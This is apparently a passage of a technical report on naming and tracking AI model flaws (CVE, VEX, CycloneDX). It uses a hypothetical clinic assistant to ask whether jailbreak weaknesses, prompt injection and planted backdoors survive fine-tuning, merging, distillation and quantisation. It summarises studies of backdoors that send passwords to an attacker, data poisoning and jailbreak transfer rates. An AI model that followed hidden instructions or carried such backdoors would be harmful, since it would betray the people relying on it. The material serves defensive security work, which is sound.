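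As an example of the opposite outcome, Keller gives seven issues in ChatGPT that attackers might exploit to leak personal data. According to Keller, such cases typically get no CVE number because they concern a system's behaviour rather than a discrete defect that a patch can remove. Yet the GitLab flaw also concerned behaviour, and a leak of personal data would seem to qualify under the working group's early distinction.

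How the vendor delivers the product may explain more. OpenAI, itself a numbering authority, generally assigns numbers to vulnerabilities in software it distributes, but not to issues on its own servers (OpenAI, 2025). It also excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions), hallucinations and policy bypasses, and directs people to report them through separate channels. A provider that repairs its own service for everyone may see little need for a public number. Without one, however, a company that has built a product on the hosted model has no shared name for the flaw and can't easily ask its supplier about it.

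A supplier's refusal to assign a number can be overruled. If the responsible authority declines to number a publicly disclosed vulnerability, or doesn't reply within 72 hours, a higher body in the program must decide whether the vulnerability exists and, if it does, have another authority assign the number. The rules also provide a tag for flaws that exist only in hosted services.

Applied to the clinic, the rules and the working group's position suggest the following outcomes.

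| Report | CVE number? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The serving framework runs code hidden in a model file | Yes, for the framework | This is an ordinary software flaw |
| A message makes the assistant reveal another patient's appointment | Probably, for the assistant | It breaches confidentiality, as in the GitLab case |
| A message gets past the input filter and does nothing else | Usually not | The filter is an imperfect detection technique |
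| Somebody has planted a hidden trigger in Alder-8B's weights | Possibly | The rules allow numbers for products that someone has modified to become malicious |
| Alder-8B tends to follow instructions hidden in its input | Doubtful | The definition could cover it, but the working group places most such issues in applications |

The second row assumes that the contractor sells the assistant publicly. Authorities should not assign CVE numbers to flaws in products that were never publicly available, so a flaw that fine-tuning introduced into a model built for one clinic would normally not have one.

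### Should models have CVE numbers?

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVEs to AI models. It compares attacks on models to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form. The database works as designed, and the application is at fault for passing on the text unchecked. NVIDIA proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model that a CVE number would help users identify and fix it. NVIDIA's answer to both questions is almost always no, because most attacks exploit properties that all models share.

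Prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection. Developers can stop SQL injection by sending commands and user input to the database separately. A language model receives both as text, and nothing reliably makes it treat the input only as data. An application can limit the damage without removing the flaw, for instance by denying the model access to the calendar.

One CVE rule covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality. If that functionality can be used securely, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own CVE number. If it cannot, one number covers them all. NVIDIA's position assumes that developers can use a susceptible model securely. Anyone who doubts this can argue under the existing rules that the model itself should get a number, although an authority that is unsure whether secure use is possible should number the products separately.

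NVIDIA's second question is harder to dismiss. A number for "Alder-8B is open to prompt injection" would add little to what everyone knows about language models. A number would be more useful for a particular phrase that reliably made Alder-8B and its derived models ignore their instructions but had no such effect on unrelated models. Users could then identify the models at risk, even if nobody had a remedy. A backdoor trained into a specific file of weights through deliberately poisoned data is similarly discrete and reproducible. NVIDIA concedes that such a backdoor may deserve a number, though it often prefers checks on where the data and weights came from.

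### Databases and report formats for AI

Others have proposed a separate system. Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024), in *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, argue that the existing databases suit static flaws in code and can't capture those that come from training data or model behaviour. They propose an Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Database (AIVD), supported by AI-BOMs, in which each entry would have fifteen elements:

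- **The entry itself:** AI-CVE ID, description, references, report date, reported by, and status
- **What is affected:** AI model details, affected software and products, and vendor
- **The flaw:** weakness type, root cause, exploitability, impact, and severity scores
- **The response:** mitigation

The sample entry from Fazelnia and colleagues shows how hard it is to decide what should get its own identifier. It describes membership inference, an attack that reveals whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The entry lists Google's Prediction API and Amazon ML as a single affected system, version "2017", but the attack could work on many other models that return detailed confidence scores. The supplier of one of those models wouldn't know whether to cite this entry or ask for a new one. Fazelnia and colleagues recognise that mapping a reported vulnerability to specific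 AI products may need further research.

They also wanted a separate catalogue of weaknesses, an AI-CWE. MITRE has instead added AI weaknesses to the existing CWE, and the CVE Program still handles AI under its general rules. Finding the relevant CVE records also takes some work. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, built a system of AI agents to sort records from 2021 to 2025 into flaws unrelated to AI, flaws in the AI supply chain and adversarial attacks on AI.

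Several public collections are already in use. The similarly named AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) classifies AI failures by the stage of development at which they arise and gives each entry its own identifier. The AI Incident Database numbers events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. These numbers don't reliably identify flaws, since one flaw can cause many incidents and one incident can involve several flaws. Keller also recommends mapping flaws to the list of top risks for language models from OWASP, a security group, and to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques. Both provide shared names, but again for categories rather than individual flaws.

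A standard report could at least make two accounts of a flaw comparable. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes standardised AI flaw reports to make flaws easier to submit, reproduce and triage. It also calls for shared infrastructure for passing reports to everyone affected, because some jailbreaks work on several providers' models. *Position* (2024), a paper on the gap between established vulnerability disclosure and AI security, calls for an independent third party to monitor incident reporting and guide those affected. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* supports a White House plan for an AI information-sharing centre. Even with a standard form, someone must decide whether two reports describe the same flaw, and such a body could do so.

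### When authors invent their own names

VEX authors don't have to wait for these efforts, because they may invent an identifier, even for a flaw whose cause isn't software. But CISA requires each statement to include or link to a description of the vulnerability. A link to the public record is enough if the flaw has a CVE number, but an author who invents an identifier must supply a description that identifies the flaw by itself.

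The contractor could publish this statement in OpenVEX while it tests its model. The identifiers are invented, and the document's header is again omitted.

```json
{
  "statements": [{
    "vulnerability": {
      "name": "EXLAB-2026-004",
      "description": "Alder-8B 1.0 often follows instructions hidden in text that it receives as data.",
      "aliases": ["CALENDAR-HIJACK"]
    },
    "products": [{ "@id": "pkg:generic/clinic-assistant@3.1" }],
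    "status": "under_investigation"
  }]
}
```

Alder-8B's publisher numbered the flaw `EXLAB-2026-004`, and a researcher named it `CALENDAR-HIJACK`. A scanner that uses either name could match the statement to an alert if it reads the `aliases` field. But the contractor can list an alias only if it knows the other name and has concluded that both refer to the same flaw.

If the contractor used only its own name for the flaw, such as `CLINIC-12`, automatic matching would fail. The clinic's scanner might hold an alert for `EXLAB-2026-004` and a statement about `CLINIC-12`, but nothing would link the two. If the contractor later declared the assistant "not affected", the alert would stay open. An "affected" statement would also have no effect in a tool that only updates existing alerts, because no alert would match it. Someone at the clinic would have to read both descriptions and decide whether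 they matched, then do the same for every other supplier. Keller expects the same trouble with duplicate reports, and warns that owners may miss exposures because their scanners lack the information needed to detect them.

Shared numbers don't remove all the manual work. The fault that let vLLM run remote code against the operator's wishes seems to have two CVE numbers. At the July 2026 forum, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat described how inconsistent product names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to match upstream vulnerabilities to affected products (CVE Program, 2026). With model flaws, both the vulnerability's name and the product's lineage are uncertain.

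The contractor's best option is probably the identifier from Alder-8B's publisher, if there is one. CISA counts a supplier's own numbering system among the well-known identifiers that authors should prefer, and everyone who has built on Alder-8B has a reason to watch that publisher. The G7's "vulnerability referencing" link could lead to the publisher's list. If the publisher doesn't acknowledge the flaw, the contractor could use an identifier from a public database such as AVID, which other suppliers can also find.

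A CVE number may soon also let customers find the status of many suppliers' products in one place. The CVE Board has discussed a pilot in which suppliers could add their own products' status to an existing CVE record for an upstream component, such as the download tool curl. Suppliers of models derived from Alder-8B could do the same only if the flaw in Alder-8B had a CVE record.

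## Do a base model's behavioural flaws reach the models built from it?

Even if everyone agrees on a name for the flaw in Alder-8B, the clinic still has to find out whether its own model has it. The contractor fine-tuned Alder-8B and then quantised it. Both steps changed the weights, so the flaw could have survived, weakened or disappeared. Researchers have tested whether flaws survive the main ways of making a derived model, mostly using jailbreaks or backdoors they planted themselves.

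### Fine-tuned models and their own base

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Yu and Sakuma (2025) used base models that were chat models already trained by their developers to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned each base model on five public datasets to make five variants, then tried jailbreaks developed on a base model against the variants. They measured the transfer success rate, which is the share of 100 harmful requests for which the same jailbreak worked on both the base model and the variant.

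The first version of the paper has these results for five variants of Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat.

| Training data of the variant | Jailbreaks from its own base | Highest rate from any of five other bases |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 59% | 3% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 54% | 4% |
| CodeAlpaca (programming) | 69% | 3% |
| CodeEvol (programming) | 60% | 1% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 60% | 1% |

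All five variants inherited the weakness, whatever their new task. Jailbreaks from Llama-2-13b, a larger model in the same family, worked hardly better than jailbreaks from other companies' models. Without a jailbreak, the base models and their variants almost never complied with a harmful request, so a contractor who tested a variant only with plain requests would have missed the weakness.

Transfer rates depend on the attack as well as the lineage. An older attack method transferred from four base models to their own variants at average rates of 12% to 24%, compared with 51% to 87% for the method Tan and colleagues developed.

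A later version of the paper covers 13 base models with between 1.1 billion and 70 billion weights. In all 65 variants, jailbreaks from the variant's own base worked between 52% and 97% of the time. Jailbreaks from an unrelated base often worked more than 60% of the time, compared with 0–4% in the first version, although the matching base still gave the highest rate in most cases. A deployer whose model descends from a different base therefore can't rely on the first version's low rates. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested 13 open models with another kind of attack and found that it transferred poorly and inconsistently, so how far unrelated models share a weakness seems to depend on the kind of attack.

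The fine-tuning in these experiments was fairly light, usually one pass through 8,000 to 80,000 examples. Varying the number of passes and the learning rate on one model made little difference. When Tan and colleagues added up to 2,000 examples of harmful requests and refusals to one variant's training data, the transfer rate fell from nearly 60% but stayed above 42%.

In a more effective countermeasure, the developer secretly rearranges and rescales the base model's weights before fine-tuning, without changing its answers. This cut the average transfer rate for variants of Llama-2-7b-chat from 69.6% to 18.2%. It would also hide the model's lineage from the simplest test that compares weights.

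### How much lineage predicts

Tan and colleagues compared models that differed in many ways, including their training data and their developers. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, separated these influences. For each of 25 text collections, they took three models from separate runs of pretraining (the initial training on a large body of text). They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models with a billion weights each. Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and the researchers compared how often each pair of models failed to refuse each prompt.

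Two models from the same pretraining run had nearly identical weaknesses, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for two models that shared only the training text and 0.779 for two that shared neither. The pattern held for all 25 collections. A record of the datasets is therefore a poor substitute for a record of the base model, at least for predicting which jailbreaks will work. It is more useful for predicting how often jailbreaks succeed against a model overall. The training text explained 49% of the differences in that rate, the pretraining run 32% and the order of the safety examples the remaining 19%, though all three estimates are rough.

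But 0.779 is also a high correlation. The tenth of prompts that worked best against one model worked about 92% as often against a model from a different run on different text. Most models are therefore exposed to jailbreaks already in circulation, and a shared base adds only a little to the estimated exposure. A shared base has more influence on which attack works best. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the most effective one was the same in 67% of pairs of models from one pretraining run, but only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same text.

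These figures probably overstate how closely a real product would resemble its base model. Chang and colleagues' related models differed only in the order of their training examples, but the clinic's contractor trained Alder-8B on entirely new material.

### Backdoors that survive further training

Unlike a weakness to jailbreaks, a backdoor is deliberate and usually narrow, so it is easier to measure whether later training removes it. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted backdoors in three programming models from Alibaba's Qwen family. When a particular comment appeared in the code, the models tried to send a file of passwords and keys to an attacker.

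The researchers then trained each model further, as an unsuspecting developer would. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 records of successfully completed programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. After each stage, they measured the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that produce the unwanted behaviour. They also repeated the experiment with a backdoor strengthened to withstand later training.

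| Model | Ordinary backdoor before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 100% | 8% | 7% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100% | 20% | 20% | 76% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 100% | 7% | 8% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor even though the developer didn't know it was there. Reinforcement learning left the rest almost unchanged. Each rate comes from 100 test cases, so a one-point difference isn't meaningful, and a result of 7% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 3% to 14%.

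A low rate can still be dangerous if an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 77% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer would probably not notice the backdoor in normal use, since it never activated in 100 test cases without the comment.

Whether the backdoor seemed to have survived also depended on where the test placed the comment. When the comment appeared at the earliest possible point in a task, the fine-tuned 3B model never responded to it in 100 attempts, and the 7B model did so twice. A developer who ran only this version of the test on the 3B model would have concluded that fine-tuning had removed the flaw.

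Other experiments found that backdoors partly survived fine-tuning. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor that made a model reveal its system prompt, then fine-tuned the model to classify news articles. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model classified 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so testing its accuracy would not have revealed the backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that typical backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning. Training methods designed to stop a model from forgetting earlier skills also tended to preserve the backdoor.

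### Flaws that the base model lacked

A derived model can also have a flaw that its base never had. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned checkpoints made from two base models and two datasets. Changing only the random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training, changed how harmful a checkpoint's answers were. Two contractors could therefore fine-tune the same base with the same data and settings and deliver models with different weaknesses.

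Poisoned data is a more serious risk. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes experiments that planted backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct during fine-tuning. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. If someone had planted enough poisoned messages among the clinic's old booking conversations, adding more clean conversations would not necessarily have prevented a backdoor.

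Some publishers remove safety behaviour on purpose. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) uses 14 models from the Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B lineages, including intentionally unsafe variants. An entirely accurate bill of materials for such a variant could still list a well-regarded base.

Adapters can introduce flaws in the same way. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that poisoned training data can reliably plant a backdoor in a LoRA adapter. Hugging Face and similar sites host hundreds of thousands of adapters, and users often merge one into a base model and deploy the result after only a quick check. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) aims to defend against this kind of attack, in which the base model itself may be sound. Combining adapters does not necessarily remove a backdoor. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes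 research in which a fused adapter kept both its backdoor and its normal performance.

### Merging

A merged model can inherit flaws from any of its parents, since its weights are roughly a weighted average of theirs. To explain how this spreads backdoors, *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) splits the change that fine-tuning made to a poisoned parent's weights into a harmless part, *c*, and a part that encodes the backdoor, *b*. If that parent has a share of λ in the merge, it adds λ*c* + λ*b* to the base model's weights. With a share of 0.36, like that of Monarch-7B's largest parent, just over a third of the backdoor's change to the weights would remain.

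A model's behaviour need not change in proportion to its weights, so the backdoor wouldn't necessarily work a third of the time. Merging might weaken the backdoor until it no longer works or leave it fully effective. Researchers have explored both possibilities. *DiffSafeMerge* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Arora and colleagues that uses merging to sanitise backdoored models, and another subtitled "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch".

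A weakness can also come from the base model that all the parents share. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) found that one jailbreak worked on several models merged from different parents with a common base. Testing the parents separately can miss a weakness, because an attacker can prepare parents that seem safe until somebody merges them, as *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes.

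### Distillation

A distilled model, or student, can share its teacher's weaknesses even though it copies none of the teacher's weights. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), researchers distilled three teachers into three students. In all three pairs, jailbreaks transferred between the two models more readily after distillation than before. Distillation also made the models' internal states more alike. In a wider comparison of 20 open-weight models and 33 attacks, the researchers found that models with similar internal states tended to share weaknesses.

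Backdoors pass less easily from teacher to student. According to *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), existing backdoors do not reliably survive distillation, but an attacker who can anticipate the data developers will use can design one that does. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) compared four ways of distilling a model and found that which of the teacher's properties survived depended on the method. Training the teacher on benchmark questions improved the student's scores with all four methods, even when the student saw only number sequences written by the teacher.

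Number sequences can carry other traits too, an effect known as subliminal learning. In the usual experiment, researchers tell a teacher model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They remove any output that refers to cats and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student may then name cats as its favourite animal much more often.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced the effect in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal states in a particular direction. This slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes, and a student trained on 10,000 samples learns a similar shift. Different models represent the same ideas differently, so the effect occurs mainly when teacher and student start as the same model. Some traits, including a love of giraffes or frogs, do not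 pass on at all. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) demonstrates the effect on seven further tasks.

Lineage tests can miss such a teacher. If the contractor had trained its copy of Alder-8B on answers from another company's fine-tuned version, comparing weights would show only that the contractor's model came from Alder-8B.

This effect may occur only under narrow conditions. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a LoRA adapter. Blank and colleagues also observed it only with LoRA training. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, and in Qwen it depended heavily on the system prompt. A student trained with Qwen's default prompt mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals when that prompt was present, compared with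 12.9% without a system prompt and 8.9% for the original model. A contractor that trains and deploys its model with the same system prompt would reproduce the conditions in which the effect was strongest. It is unclear whether a security flaw would spread this way as easily as a tendency to mention wolves.

More often, distillation weakens the student's existing safety training. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that three student models became easier to attack on most safety benchmarks after distillation on harmless data. In the worst cases, the attack success rate almost tripled. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that distillation intended to make students safer made them less safe, even though jailbreaks worked on the teacher,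 OpenAI's o1-mini, only 3.1% of the time. The paper suggests that the students amplified the teacher's small weaknesses, but they may instead have lost some of their own safety training, as fine-tuned models often do.

Even models given similar treatment can change in opposite directions. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) examined models distilled on the written reasoning of larger ones. After distillation, the success rate of one type of attack against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rose from 7.9% to 58.6%, while Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B became more resistant to it.

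### Quantisation

Quantisation seems less likely to remove an inherited flaw than the other changes the clinic's contractor made. Tan and colleagues compared variants of eight base models at 16 bits and four bits per weight. The share of jailbreaks that transferred from the base model differed by at most five percentage points between the two versions.

Quantization can add flaws, however. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) tested three models on questions designed to reveal social bias. At three bits per weight, the models gave stereotyped answers to between 6% and 21% of the questions on which they had shown no bias at full precision. In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026), a model that had refused to write a phishing message at 16 bits wrote one at four bits without a jailbreak. This is a single example, but it shows that a compressed copy can respond differently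 from the original to the same request.

Compression doesn't always make a model less safe. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews earlier studies and finds mixed results. Heavy compression can increase a model's vulnerability, while moderate compression may make jailbreaks less effective. Methods that train the model further while compressing it tend to weaken its safety. *Silent Alarm* (2026) likewise notes that compression can strengthen a model's tendency to refuse.

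An attacker can exploit the difference between a model and its quantised version. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) cites an attack in which a model behaves normally at full precision but maliciously after quantisation. If the contractor tested `clinic-desk-8b` but shipped `clinic-desk-8b-q4`, the test results might not apply to the file on the clinic's server.

### What the clinic can infer

In Tan and colleagues' experiments, between 66% and 85% of jailbreaks transferred to variants made with LoRA, the method used to make the clinic's model. Four-bit compression made little difference. The contractor should therefore expect the assistant to have inherited Alder-8B's tendency to follow hidden instructions until tests show otherwise. This is an extrapolation, because getting a model to answer a harmful request differs from getting it to obey instructions hidden in a patient's message.

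Lineage adds more to the estimate when a flaw is specific to one base model. Almost every language model is vulnerable to prompt injection, so a product of unknown origin is nearly as likely to be affected as a known descendant of Alder-8B. Lineage matters much more for a backdoor planted in Alder-8B. Suppose, for illustration, that half of Alder-8B's descendants still have the backdoor and no other models do. A product whose bill of materials lists Alder-8B then has a 50% chance of being affected. In the earlier example, a product that didn't mention Alder-8B still had about a 16% chance of descending from it, which gives it about an 8% chance of having the backdoor. A negative result from Stemma would lower the chance of a backdoor to about 1.5%.

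Such estimates can help a deployer with many products decide which to test first, but they can't establish whether a particular product is affected. Models built from the same base differ with their training data, adapters and even random seeds, and a model with a clean base can acquire a flaw at any later step. If the contractor served fifty clinics with fifty adapters on one copy of Alder-8B, it would have to test the model with each adapter, at the precision used in deployment.

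## What can "affected", "not affected" and "fixed" mean when no version removes the flaw?

Suppose the contractor has tested its model and found that it sometimes follows instructions hidden in a patient's message. The contractor's statement about `EXLAB-2026-004`, the flaw in Alder-8B, still has the status "under investigation", and it now has to replace that with an answer. For the PyTorch flaw, the answer came from a version number and a search for calls to `torch.load`. Alder-8B has no corrected release, and its weights contain no function to search for.

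The contractor first has to decide which product the statement describes. If, as NVIDIA argues, flaws of this kind belong to the application, the useful statement describes the clinic assistant and lists the model as the flawed subcomponent. The assistant could then be "not affected" even though its model is flawed, but the contractor would need a reason good enough to justify the clinic taking no action.

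### The five reasons for "not affected"

"Component not present" is the strongest reason when the lineage is known. If the contractor had built the assistant on an unrelated base model, a backdoor planted in Alder-8B could not have come with that model. To give this reason, the contractor would have to know the lineage of every model in the product, including the input filter, and rule out that any of them was trained on Alder-8B's answers.

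The same code would be misleading for the clinic's actual model, because the assistant contains a fine-tuned and compressed descendant of Alder-8B rather than the original file. An author could therefore satisfy CISA's wording and still leave the clinic exposed. For behavioural flaws, the "component" has to include every model derived from the flawed one. A product built on an unrelated base model isn't affected by `EXLAB-2026-004`, but it probably follows hidden instructions too.

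The justification "vulnerable code not present" has no clear counterpart in model weights. A compiler can remove a function from a program, and a developer can confirm that it is gone, but the contractor can't delete the numbers that make a model follow hidden instructions or inspect the file to show that the tendency is missing. The justification does work if the flaw arrived at a known time, because CISA accepts it for versions that predate a fault. If somebody poisoned the data used to train Alder-8B 1.1, a contractor that had built on version 1.0 could use it. A contractor that had fine-tuned version 1.1 until it passed its tests could not, because those tests can't show whether the cause of the behaviour remains.

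"Vulnerable code not in execute path" applies when the flaw is in a capability the product never uses. Suppose Alder-8B could also read images, and a researcher found that it obeyed text hidden in a picture. If the assistant accepted only text, the part of the model that processes images would never run. CISA gives a similar example of code that runs only on a hardware module the customer hasn't installed. The contractor would have to confirm that nothing turns attachments into images for the model, and check again if the clinic ever added an upload button. The justification wouldn't apply to an attack that works only in a language the clinic doesn't use, such as Portuguese, because anyone could still send the assistant a message in that language.

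*Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI* (2026) presents a system that tries to automate this judgement by combining an AI-BOM with records of what the software did while running. The system classed some AI components as "not affected", but kept the same vulnerabilities "affected" in workloads that called external tools. Using the AI-BOM instead of matching against an ordinary SBOM changed the outcome in 31% of AI-specific cases. Those vulnerabilities were in serving frameworks, connectors and runtime libraries, so the result doesn't apply to flaws in model weights. Records that code didn't run during one period also don't prove that it can never run.

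"Vulnerable code cannot be controlled by adversary" fits a system that takes no untrusted input. For example, the clinic could use the same model to summarize its own appointment statistics for the manager. An attacker would first have to break into the clinic's records, which is the kind of extra step CISA has in mind. The assistant can't qualify because it reads messages from the public. Restricting it to registered patients wouldn't be enough, since a patient could be the attacker or could paste in text from a malicious email. An attacker could also reach the model through the document index if the clinic adds leaflets written by outsiders.

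A filter in front of a model does not justify the claim "Inline mitigations already exist" if it sometimes fails, because CISA requires complete prevention. But this requirement covers only known attack "vectors", a word that can be read in two ways. If each wording of an attack is a separate vector, the contractor could block every published prompt and truthfully sign the statement, which would become false as soon as someone published a new prompt. If the vector is the route, in this case a patient's message, the filter has to stop every hidden instruction that arrives that way. CISA's example of a built-in firewall favours the second reading, because the firewall blocks the port whatever the attacker tries to send.

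Ordinary code around the model can sometimes meet this standard. CISA's examples of inline mitigations include a component whose output and effects are verifiable. The contractor could program the booking tool to check who has logged in and refuse any change to another patient's appointment. A hidden instruction might still cause the model to request such a change, but the tool would reject it.

Whether this makes the assistant "not affected" depends on how broadly the flaw is described, because a supplier can rule out a narrow flaw much more easily than a broad one. If `CALENDAR-HIJACK` meant only cancelling other patients' appointments, the check would justify that status. But the contractor's statement uses the name as an alias for Alder-8B's whole tendency to follow hidden instructions. A malicious message could still make the assistant cancel the patient's own appointment or give bad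 advice about preparing for a blood test.

### Do the finer codes in CycloneDX help?

Ecma International's CycloneDX standard defines six analysis states, nine justifications and five responses. The state `exploitable` means an attacker may be able to exploit the vulnerability directly or indirectly, and `in_triage` means somebody is investigating it. `false_positive` would apply if a scanner had linked the assistant to Alder-8B because of incorrect metadata.

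`resolved` means the supplier has remedied the vulnerability. `resolved_with_pedigree` adds evidence, either a commit history or a record of the exact changes. For a library, a reviewer can read the changed lines and see, for example, that a missing length check was added. A comparison of two weight files could show billions of changed numbers without revealing whether the flaw is gone.

The justifications vary in how well they suit a model.

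| CycloneDX justification | Meaning | Use for a behavioural flaw |
|---|---|---|
| `code_not_present` | The supplier or a build tool has removed the code | Only for a separable part, such as a backdoored adapter |
| `code_not_reachable` | The product does not invoke the code at runtime | An unused capability, such as image input |
| `requires_configuration` | Exploitation needs an option to be set or unset | An attack that works only if the assistant can change bookings without staff approval |
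| `requires_dependency` | Exploitation needs a dependency that is absent | An attack that needs an email tool the assistant doesn't have |
| `requires_environment` | Exploitation needs an environment that is absent | An attack that needs public access to a system on a closed network |
| `protected_by_compiler` | Exploitation needs a compiler flag to be set or unset | No clear use |
| `protected_at_runtime` | Something prevents exploits at runtime | A check in the booking tool that rejects forbidden changes |
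| `protected_at_perimeter` | A physical, logical or network perimeter blocks attacks | A barrier that keeps all untrusted text away from the model |
| `protected_by_mitigating_control` | Preventive measures reduce the likelihood or impact | A filter that stops most attacks |

The three `requires_` codes are the most useful additions because each specifies a condition outside the weights that somebody can check without understanding the model. As with the vLLM flaw, though, the statement is true only as long as the condition is met.

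The justification code `protected_by_mitigating_control` accurately describes an imperfect filter, but using it can lead to the wrong status. CycloneDX's guide *Vulnerability Exploitability* gives the example of a fictional billing application marked `not_affected` by the Log4j flaw, with this justification, because it checks its input thoroughly. The same record includes advice that customers upgrade, and lists both `will_not_fix` and `update` as responses. A scanner that acted on the `not_affected` state would close the alert, even though the justification means only that the control reduces the risk.

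Ecma International defines a workaround in almost the same terms, as something that reduces a vulnerability's likelihood or impact. The contractor can therefore record its filter either as a reason for `not_affected`, which closes the alert, or as a workaround for an `exploitable` flaw, which leaves the alert open. If attacks still get through occasionally, the contractor should record the filter as a workaround.

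The response `can_not_fix` suits a contractor that can't remove the tendency from Alder-8B. `will_not_fix` suits a supplier that considers the behaviour acceptable, as some do. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' bug bounty and disclosure policies, found that vendors usually accept reports of data poisoning and model extraction but exclude some other model flaws relatively often. The travel company Skyscanner called some issues "acceptable behavior from LLM models". The other responses are `update`, `rollback` and `workaround_available`. A statement can include several responses, so `exploitable` with `can_not_fix` and `workaround_available` describes the clinic's position quite well.

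CycloneDX has no "possibly not affected" state for a supplier that thinks its product is probably safe. Piotr, a developer who raised this on a mailing list, recommended explaining in the `detail` field how the author reached a conclusion. He also objected to authors marking a flaw `exploitable` when they have done no analysis and just want users to upgrade. For a model, the analysis would consist mainly of tests.

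### How much does a clean test prove?

Suppose every test attack on the assistant fails. If each attempt has the same probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the success rate at which a completely clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

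The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

| Tests, all clean | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Expected successes in 10,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 295 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate could be far below the bound, or even zero. But 300 clean tests are still compatible with about 100 successes in 10,000 attempts. If the true rate equaled the bound, an attacker who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

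The contractor can also work backwards from the number of attacks it expects. If the clinic received 500 malicious messages a year and wanted fewer than one to succeed on average, the success rate would have to be below 0.2%. Showing that would take about 1,500 tests with no successful attack, and the tests would have to resemble the real attacks.

Test prompts are often less varied than they look. Suppose the contractor's 300 prompts were 30 attacks, each worded ten ways, and all ten wordings of an attack always succeeded or failed together. The contractor would in effect have run 30 tests, and the upper bound would rise from 1% to 9.5%.

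Attackers who adapt cause a more serious problem. Someone whose first message fails can read the reply, change the message and try again. Each attempt then depends on earlier ones and may be more likely to succeed. Attackers also look for whatever works rather than choosing at random from the contractor's list of prompts, and tests in which one kind of attack never succeeds put no upper limit on the success rate of another kind.

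The contractor can't multiply the failure rates of its safeguards either. If the model followed 40% of hidden instructions and the filter missed 5% of them, attacks would succeed 2% of the time, provided the two failures were unrelated. An attacker who searched for messages that both got past the filter and worked on the model would succeed more often.

An average rate can also hide how reliably individual messages work. A rate of 1% could mean that every malicious message works one time in 100, or that one message in 100 works every time. In the second case, an attacker who finds the working message can send it to every clinic with the same assistant and succeed almost every time. To help tell the two cases apart, the contractor could send each prompt repeatedly, as Chang and colleagues did when they collected 20 answers to every jailbreak.

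### What would count as "fixed"?

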